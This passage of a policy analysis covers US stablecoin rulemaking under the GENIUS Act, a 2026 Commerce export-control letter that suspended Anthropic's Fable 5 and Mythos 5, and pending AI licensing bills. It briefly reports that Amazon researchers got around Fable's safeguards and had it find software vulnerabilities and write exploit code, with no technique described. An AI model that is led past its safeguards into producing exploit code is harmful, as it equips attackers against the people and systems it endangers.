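| Federal Reserve | subsidiaries of the banks it supervises | September 2026 | no; not yet proposed |

The OCC finished first, announcing its final rule on October 21, 15 months after the Act became law. About half of that time passed before the proposal. In September the OCC had been aiming for November, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules*. The rule covers everything the Act requires of the OCC except money laundering and sanctions, which *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) says a separate rule written with the Treasury will cover.

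Congress had already made many of the decisions. The Act requires at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of stablecoins and lists the assets that qualify, including Treasury securities with 93 days or less to maturity. It also bars regulators from adding approval requirements beyond those it lists. The remaining arguments were about details. BlackRock, for instance, asked the OCC to drop a possible 20% cap on reserves held in tokenized form. No regulator had to decide who needed a license, the question that slowed CISA.

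A detailed statute can explain only part of the difference, because the Federal Reserve worked under the same one. It proposed its main rules on September 24, 2026, two months after the deadline for finishing them (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*). The OCC had a final rule less than four weeks later. The OCC had more kinds of issuer to supervise, and its leaders strongly supported the law. The agencies also had to coordinate, and banks and financial technology companies asked the FDIC to remove differences between its proposal and the OCC's (Law360, *FDIC Urged To Align Stablecoin Rules With Other Regulators*).

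### What the law says about late rules

The GENIUS Act sets no penalty for an agency that misses the deadline. The Act takes effect 18 months after enactment or 120 days after the federal regulators issue final rules, whichever is earlier. After September 20, 2026, new rules could no longer bring the date forward, so the Act will take effect on January 18, 2027. Companies have less time to prepare because regulators finished late and the delay did not postpone the ban.

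Faster rulemaking would have started the ban sooner, so a company that wanted more time had a reason to welcome some delay, at least until September. After September, delay only made its position worse.

The Act also sets deadlines for regulators to review applications. The regulator has 30 days to say whether an application is substantially complete, and must decide within 120 days of receiving a complete one. If it misses that deadline, the applicant gets its license automatically. The regulator may refuse only if it finds that the applicant's activities would be unsafe or unsound, based on factors such as the applicant's finances and its managers' records. It must explain a refusal in writing and offer a hearing.

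Suppose a company files a complete application with the OCC on January 4, 2027. The ban begins two weeks later, but the OCC has until May 4 to decide. Between those dates, the company can issue stablecoins only if the OCC waives the Act's requirements, which it can do for up to 12 months for companies whose applications are pending when the Act takes effect. If the OCC has not decided by May 4, the company receives its license automatically.

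The waiver helps only if the regulator is accepting applications before January 18, because otherwise no application can be pending. When the OCC announced its final rule, it had not yet said when it would start accepting them. A regulator that needs more time can also delay the automatic license by asking for more information, because the 120 days do not run while an application is incomplete. Congress anticipated this and required annual reports on applications that remain incomplete after 180 days.

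The transition is longer for sales of existing stablecoins. Crypto exchanges and similar businesses can generally keep selling coins from unapproved issuers until July 2028, but foreign issuers must be able to comply with US legal orders.

Automatic approval would be much riskier for frontier models than for stablecoins. A stablecoin issuer that gets a license by default must still hold reserves and submit to supervision, and the regulator can later stop it from issuing more coins. An AI developer with a default license could release a model before testing was finished, and if it published the weights, no regulator could recall them. But without automatic approval, a slow agency could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely. Congress could reduce both risks by setting a firm time limit, letting the agency extend it once for stated safety reasons, and paying for enough examiners to meet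 it.

A fixed starting date would be easier to copy. Congress did something similar in 1984, when it told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste and banned from landfills any listed waste that had no standard by May 8, 1990. The EPA issued the last group of standards that month. The threat of a ban worked partly because industry also wanted the rules on time. If a ban on unlicensed frontier models began on a fixed date, developers would also want the licensing rule finished by then. Under a law like the one on cyber incident reports, whose duties start only with the final rule, they would benefit from every month of delay.

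### Taking a late agency to court

An agency that misses a deadline does not normally lose its power to act. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Secretary had taken longer than the 120 days the law allowed to decide whether a county had misspent federal money. The Supreme Court held that he could still recover the money, because Congress had not said that missing the deadline would end his power to do so. Companies therefore can't avoid the OCC's rule just because it came three months late.

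Someone harmed by the delay can ask a court to order the agency to act. The Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." Under this provision, a court can order only a specific step that the law requires, such as issuing a rule, and can't dictate what the rule should contain.

Courts disagree about whether they must order an agency to act after it misses a statutory deadline. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, has held that they must if the statute sets a firm date. The D.C. Circuit weighs several factors under a 1984 decision known as *TRAC*, including Congress's timetable, whether the delay endangers health, and whether an order would pull staff away from more urgent work.

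That last factor can defeat a plaintiff with an otherwise strong case. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit agreed with Barr Laboratories, a generic drug company, that the FDA was missing a 180-day deadline for deciding on its applications. The court still refused to intervene, because moving Barr to the front of the line would only have pushed other companies back. A developer waiting for a late AI license could lose for the same reason if the agency had a long queue.

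When courts do step in, they usually negotiate a new timetable with the parties. A food safety law signed in January 2011 required the FDA to write a series of major rules, most within about 18 months. Advocacy groups sued in August 2012. In April 2013, a federal judge in California ruled that the FDA had broken the law, asked both sides to suggest a schedule, and then set a final deadline of June 2015. A settlement moved the deadline for the last rule to May 2016, and the groups waited more than three years after the ruling for all the rules.

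The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on payments by oil and mining companies took even longer. Congress had required the rule by April 2011. The commission issued it in August 2012, after the charity Oxfam sued, and a court threw it out in 2013. Oxfam sued again in September 2014. A year later a judge ordered the commission to speed up, and it issued a new version in June 2016. That was so late in the presidency that Congress could still use the Congressional Review Act to cancel the rule in February 2017, after the next president took office. A third version followed in December 2020, almost ten years after the deadline.

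Judges can put more pressure on an agency when they can decide what happens if it does nothing. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit gave the State Department four months to rule on an Iranian opposition group's long-delayed request to come off the US terrorist list, and said that if the department failed to act, the court would take the group off the list itself. That remedy suited a yes-or-no decision about one organization, but it wouldn't work for a licensing rule, because a court can't write one.

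A lawsuit over delay also requires a plaintiff who is willing to sue and can show an injury. The cyber rule would most directly affect the organizations that would have to report incidents, and they have little reason to want it sooner. A company shut out of the stablecoin market because no regulator would accept its application could show a clear injury, but a suit filed the day after the July 2026 deadline would probably not have produced a ruling before the OCC finished its rule. For a frontier AI rule, safety groups would be the most willing to sue over delay, but they might struggle to show a concrete injury. Congress could help by writing a right to sue into the licensing law, although the Constitution would still require the groups to show some injury of their own.

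### Which rulemaking would AI licensing resemble?

| Feature | Cyber incident reports | Stablecoins | Frontier AI licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations covered | about 316,000 in the proposal | probably dozens at first | a handful |
| Staff and experience | mostly voluntary programs; heavy staff losses | established bank regulators with licensing staff | model testers, but no licensing staff |
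| Industry support | accepted the aim, opposed the scope | issuers wanted federal licenses | uncertain |
| White House priority | moderate, with a focus on reducing overlap | very high | low so far; the June 2026 frameworks are voluntary |

The main advantage AI licensing would share with the stablecoin rules is the small number of companies involved. An agency can meet every frontier developer in person, and a narrow threshold would avoid most of the objections CISA faced from hospitals, utilities and food companies. But if the license also covered companies that modify existing models or build products on them, the number could rise into the thousands.

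An AI licensing agency would resemble CISA more than the OCC in staff and experience. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but it has never had to decide whether a company may sell one. CISA had likewise worked mainly through voluntary partnerships, apart from a chemical plant security program that lapsed in 2023. The OCC has licensed banks since the Civil War and could use familiar tools for stablecoins, such as capital requirements and examinations, while an AI agency would have to decide which tests count as evidence that a model is safe.

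Industry support for AI licensing is harder to predict. Stablecoin companies wanted federal licenses because approval would reassure customers and banks, and many of them would no longer need separate state licenses. Frontier developers can already release models nationwide without a federal license. They might accept one in exchange for exemption from conflicting state laws, but otherwise it would mostly add cost and delay.

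Political support would probably matter most. When the OCC finished its rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the GENIUS Act "a watershed moment in American finance." An administration that supported AI licensing as strongly could move staff, shorten White House review and settle disputes between agencies. The OCC's 15 months from statute to final rule is therefore closer to a best case for AI than a typical one. CISA had already taken more than 55 months by November 2026, under a law that also gave it clear authority.

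| Rule | Source of authority | Statute to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Final rule to first court ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident reports | 2022 law that lets CISA define who must report | 24½ months | more than 31 months | no final rule | due October 2025; under White House review in November 2026 |
| OCC stablecoin rule | 2025 law that creates the license | 7½ months | 7½ months | no known ruling | three months late; takes effect January 18, 2027 |

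## Licensing AI models under existing law

The OCC took 15 months to turn the stablecoin statute into a licensing rule, with strong White House support. By contrast, the Commerce Department used a single letter on June 12, 2026, to impose a license requirement on two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a 2018 export law, and by midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for all users worldwide.

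The government can therefore move very fast without a new statute. But export law is about foreigners' access to technology, and the other laws proposed as a basis for AI licensing don't clearly allow the government to license training or release within the United States either.

### Four existing laws

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) examined whether existing laws could support a system for licensing AI hardware, training and distribution. They reviewed laws as different as the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law, and concluded that the short answer was "no." The four laws below were among those they considered most promising.

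The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a license to export, reexport or transfer technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act also covers "in-country" transfers, which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. Inside the United States, it applies mainly through "deemed exports", where giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A company with only American staff could train a model and release it to American customers without exporting anything. But the leading developers employ many foreign researchers. A license requirement for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could keep those researchers from working on their own company's models, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

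The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency block or license dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In February, the Supreme Court rejected the tariffs that President Trump had based on the Act. The Treasury has used the Act to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it is better suited than export law to controlling remote access. But an American's use of an American model usually involves no foreign interest, so the Act wouldn't cover it. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials," and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a model and its answers arguably qualify.

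The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to purely domestic business. One part lets the President demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used it in January 2024 to make developers report safety test results. Another part lets the President make companies put defense contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A President might try to use that power to keep computing capacity from a training run, though the Act places limits on using it to control the distribution of goods in the civilian market. Opponents of the reporting requirement argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues thought this objection to reporting was weak, but it would be much stronger against a license. When they wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025, so using it now depends on whether it has been renewed.

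The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices, which could include releasing a dangerous model or lying about its safety. But the FTC mostly acts after the fact, and the Act doesn't require anyone to ask permission before selling a product. A rule that declared every unlicensed release unfair would face the same objections as the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions, so the Act is more useful for monitoring AI than for licensing it.

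| Law | Main power | Training in the United States | Release to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | license exports and sharing with foreign nationals | only through foreign staff | no |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | block or license dealings with a foreign interest | only if a foreign party has an interest | generally no |
| Defense Production Act | demand reports, prioritize contracts, allocate resources | reports, but a license is doubtful | reports, but a license is doubtful |
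| Federal Trade Commission Act | act against unfair or deceptive practices | hardly | mostly after the fact |

### The AI diffusion rule

Commerce first tried to license exports of AI models in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AI diffusion rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also limited how many AI chips companies could send to most countries. Commerce published the rule as an interim final rule and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it.

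On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it until then. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Legal commentators disagree about whether Commerce completed the repeal. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions only a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce no longer had a working control on model weights when it became worried about Anthropic's models a year later.

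The diffusion rule was also narrower than the order Commerce sent to Anthropic. It covered a model's weights, which would let a foreign company run its own copy, but not ordinary customers' use of a model on the developer's servers.

### A voluntary order, then a letter

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then give the government up to 30 days of access before sharing such a model with other trusted partners.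 According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing the framework as authority for a license, but it doesn't forbid them to use another law. The order separately preserves every agency's existing legal powers, and companies can't enforce any part of the order in court.

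Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government before the release. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had approved Fable's release.

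Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government received a report of this, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

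Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a license. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. This one required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice" (News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). That included foreign tourists in New York and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Each license would have needed an individual application, so the requirement was in practice a ban for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

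Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was section 4817 of the export law, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation, section 744.22, that applies when an export poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He didn't mention the Amazon report or any cybersecurity concern.

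### How access returned

Access came back in stages, and never through the licenses that the letter told Anthropic to apply for.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote again to exempt a list of approved US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but only for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the controls stayed in place for everyone else. The less restricted version therefore returned first, for users the government had approved, while the public version with strong safeguards stayed offline for another five days. That order makes sense if Commerce was mainly worried about who could use the models, though most product regulation works the other way around.

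Lutnick completely withdrew the controls on June 30, after imposing them on June 12, and Anthropic reopened Fable to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

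These promises resemble conditions on a license, but they are not backed by a regulation and apply to only one company. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane called the result a truce.

### Why it took days

Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rulemaking requirements and its provisions on judicial review (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). Commerce therefore did not have to propose a rule, take comments, wait 30 days or claim that an emergency gave it good cause to skip those steps. The same exemption had allowed it to issue the diffusion rule without first proposing it.

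An is-informed letter is even faster than an interim final rule. White House review under Executive Order 12866 covers regulations of general application, not an instruction to one company. The export law requires the President to notify two committees in Congress before amending the export regulations, but a letter doesn't amend them. The other departments that normally review export licenses have no required role either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that Commerce had not put the letter through interagency review and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

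The total lead time was therefore a few days at most, whereas an agency takes about four years to write an ordinary significant rule from scratch. Commerce could move this quickly only because Congress had given it the power in 2018 to control exports. The letter would be a poor precedent for a domestic licensing rule, which would have no such exemption unless Congress wrote one.

### Is using a model an export?

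The legal basis for controlling model weights is fairly strong. Someone who obtains the weights has the technology and can run it without the developer. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order, called the government's overall legal theory plausible and described weights as the cleanest fit for export law. But Fable's weights stay on the company's servers, and ordinary users receive only answers to the questions they send.

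Commerce had long treated that kind of remote use as not being an export. It said so about cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a "release" of it. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is also not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

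Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. However, a court might give the bill little weight, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubtful question.

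The government's best reply is distillation, in which a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a competitor can copy a model's abilities by using it enough, giving access is not so different from handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that object code raises the same problem and the regulations still exclude it. The distillation argument also justifies limits on bulk use better than it justifies banning a single question from a student in Canada.

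Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. Working instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole, including ordinary uses such as help with spreadsheets, and he did not identify a controlled item that they would help anyone make.

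His two stated grounds also have problems. Section 4817 allows Commerce to impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a license, but only for technology identified through a process that includes public notice and comment (statute text on govinfo). On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Commerce might point to a 2018 notice that asked for comments on AI and many other technologies, but that was years before models like these existed.

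Commerce could have used broader powers. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* explains that the bureau has always been able to impose its own controls for national security reasons, and that since 2012 it has had a special list, 0Y521, for items it had not previously controlled. Lutnick did not use that list. Doing so would have required publishing the control, which could then have applied to every developer with a similar model.

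Section 744.22 is aimed at military intelligence in a limited group of countries, but Lutnick's order required a license for every foreign person in every country. A hacking tool could interest Russian or Chinese intelligence, and Commerce could argue that their agents might pose as customers anywhere. That might justify identity checks or a ban in high-risk countries, but it is harder to see how it justifies requiring a license for a British hospital or a Japanese engineer at Anthropic.

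### How a court might rule

Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its product on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the export law and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

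There is no known ruling, and the court may never reach the main question. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue there is nothing left to decide. It made that argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023), a case about digital files for 3D-printed guns, after the State Department stopped controlling their export. Courts are usually wary of this argument when a defendant voluntarily ends a policy it could bring back. To suggest that Commerce could do so, Legion could cite Kessler's testimony in July that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

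A challenger must also get around the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally provides the right to sue over agency action. Constitutional claims remain possible, as do claims that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. But in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said the latter rarely succeed and generally require the agency to have violated a specific prohibition. A company could instead defy the order and defend itself when Commerce tried to punish it, but few would, because willful violations of the export law can mean up to 20 years in prison.

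The exemption may even weaken *Loper Bright*'s force for export controls, because that decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act and Congress exempted export controls from the Act's judicial review provisions. Judges would probably still read the statute for themselves, because Chief Justice Roberts also appealed to the courts' traditional role in interpreting the law. But Commerce could ask for more leeway than other agencies get, especially since three justices in the tariff case thought the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

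If a court reached the merits, it would probably uphold a control on sending model weights abroad. A worldwide ban on remote access looks much harder to defend. Under ordinary review, Commerce would have to explain why it had abandoned its long-standing view of cloud services without a rule or any public explanation. Under the more forgiving test of whether an agency exceeded its powers, Commerce might win on that point, because nothing in the export law expressly forbids it to treat access as an export. The challenger's best argument would then be that section 4817 requires notice and comment.

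Americans lost access too, but that would not necessarily make the order unlawful. The license requirement applied only to foreign persons, and government lawyers would say Anthropic decided how to comply. Export controls often have domestic side effects. Legion could answer that a 90-minute deadline left Anthropic no choice, so the domestic shutdown was a predictable result of the order.

Suppose instead that Anthropic had built a reliable nationality check and offered Fable only to US citizens and permanent residents. If Commerce had still required a license, it would have been licensing domestic release, which the export law does not authorize. An export control can therefore block domestic use only while the developer cannot separate American customers from foreign ones. A developer that can do so could release a model to Americans without Commerce's approval, provided it also kept the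 controlled technology from its foreign staff.

### From one letter to a licensing system?

On June 26, the day Commerce eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8, 12 days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

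The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies now know what might happen if they ignore the government's wishes. It accepts that no single step created a license, but says that the order, the Anthropic letter and the GPT-5.6 approval together amount to one.

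That description is partly right. The June 12 letter was a license requirement in the strict sense, since it forbade foreign access without government approval. The framework, as the executive order describes it, forbids nothing. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 publicly at its own risk, and it may also have had commercial or security reasons to cooperate. But it changed its plans when officials asked, and released the model broadly after they approved. For a developer with foreign customers, a request backed by the threat of an export control can have much the same effect as a license requirement.

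This system is less dependable than a license for both the government and developers. The government's threat depends on an untested legal theory that a court could reject. Developers have no published standard to meet, no deadline by which officials must answer and no formal refusal to appeal. Under the stablecoin law, by contrast, a regulator that fails to decide within 120 days must let the applicant go ahead.

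### The case for the order and against it

The administration argues that it faced an urgent danger and used the power it had. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable could serve as a cyberweapon. He said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment, and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such assessments. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

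Speed is the strongest part of this case. If a flaw in a public model let amateurs attack power grids, a rule that took four years would come too late to help, and explaining the flaw publicly might teach attackers how to exploit it. A fast order is also easier to correct. Commerce reversed itself in 18 days, whereas an agency usually needs another round of notice and comment to repeal an ordinary rule.

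Anthropic disputes the facts. It says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. It also says that the center tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implied. But this is the company's account of the assessment, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the bypass was.

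The uneven treatment is easier to document. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was also in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a published threshold would have made that suspicion much easier to answer because it would also have applied to OpenAI and Google.

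Secrecy also caused practical problems. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later, so other developers could not tell what had triggered the order or how to avoid one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies before funding more enforcement.

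R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods through chokepoints, which would make them a poor fit for software. Fable is a partial counterexample, because a model that runs only on its developer's servers has an obvious chokepoint, and the order took effect within hours. The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, because a letter to the developer cannot recall copies of weights that have already been published.

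Several critics of the order still want the government to have the power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that officials should have that power under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. The Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. Some bills now before Congress propose emergency powers. The dispute is mostly over who sets the standard and whether a company can challenge the decision.

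| Action | Source of authority | Proposal to final rule | Months to first court ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule | export control law, 2018 | no proposal | no known ruling | dropped after 4 months, just before the compliance date |
| Letter to Anthropic | export control law, 2018 | no proposal | no known ruling | eased after 14 days; withdrawn after 18 |
| GPT-5.6 limited release | none; government request | no rule | none | broad release approved after 12 days |

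## The AI bills of 2026 and a timetable for a licensing rule

Export law does not let the Commerce Department control AI model releases within the United States, so a domestic license needs a new statute. The main AI bills of 2025 and 2026 would all give the government more power over frontier models, but only one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release. If Congress passed such a law on July 1, 2027, the licensing rule would probably not bind developers until about the middle of 2030. If the agency moved as fast as the OCC did with stablecoins, the rule could bind them by December 2028.

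### What the bills would authorize

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. The bill came from a longer discussion draft released only seven weeks earlier, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI.

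The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a license for auditors, not for models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private "independent verification organizations." Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

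The bill's registration requirement looks more like a model license, but nobody has to approve the model. From one year after enactment, it bars developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, from building or running a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only owners, offices and contacts, and a developer complies by filing it and paying a fee. An official who later tried to turn registration into an approval requirement would have a weak case, because Congress would have used "license" for auditors and a different term for developers.

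Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, so the Secretary could suspend a model for 135 days before needing a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Only the federal district court in Washington could review the order, with appeals going to the D.C. Circuit.

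The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which could lead to disputes in court. The Secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if the harm is years away. A developer would answer that "imminent" must mean the harm is close. The bill does not expressly let the Secretary decide which reading is correct, so under Loper Bright a judge would decide.

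Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That limit might not have prevented the June 2026 order against Anthropic, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, not catastrophic risk.

Trahan revised the bill in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the two are still talking. The paper rates the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. The bill still relies on private auditors and lets the government block dangerous models.

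The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to December 2. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only bipartisan bill of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would cover models that pose what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

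A power to block a model's release differs from a licensing requirement because the developer can release the model if the Secretary does nothing. Under a licensing requirement, the developer would have to wait for approval.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, which would in effect put the Trump administration's current informal approach into law. Like FRONTIER, the bill leaves testing to private organizations.

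Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program and bars developers from releasing an advanced model unless they take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over information and submit to tests, but would not have to pass them.

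| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a release | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | introduced July 23 | emergency orders only | private auditors |
| FRONTIER, November revision | revised without Obernolte | can block dangerous models | private auditors |
| SAFE | discussion draft | federal standards; Secretary can block | government evaluators |
| MONITOR | introduced December 3 | approval needed first | private organizations |
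| Hawley–Blumenthal | introduced September 2025 | must take part in testing | Energy Department |

Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027 expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. To enact a licensing law by July 1, 2027, the next Congress would therefore have to pass a new bill within six months. The Senate's recent record is not encouraging. In September, negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

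State law is one of the main obstacles. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called FRONTIER's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress removed its sweeping override of state AI laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE and MONITOR all leave stronger state laws in place, which answers Bullock's objection but removes developers' best reason to support a federal license. The arithmetic below uses July 2027 for convenience, though that date is probably optimistic.

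### The deadlines in FRONTIER and SAFE

The July text of FRONTIER gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules: minimum contents for developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. All three must go through notice and comment under section 553. If the bill were enacted on July 1, 2027, the rules would be due on December 28. Two full White House reviews would take all 180 days, leaving no time to draft proposals or read comments. The Under Secretary would also be setting up a new office.

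Some of the bill's requirements would take effect even if that deadline were missed. From July 1, 2028, large developers would still have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it, and register. The bill lists what a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds, model-weight security and incident response, so developers could write one without waiting for the rule.

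The stricter assessments by licensed auditors would come much later. A very large developer's deadline is one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first auditor with room for a client. If the auditor rule took as long as the OCC's stablecoin rule and the first license came four months after the rule took effect, that deadline would be in April 2030. The first license could take longer, because the Under Secretary must find that every element of an auditor's plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection against catastrophe. A cautious official might struggle to make that finding for any plan, and any delay in licensing would also postpone the developers' duty.

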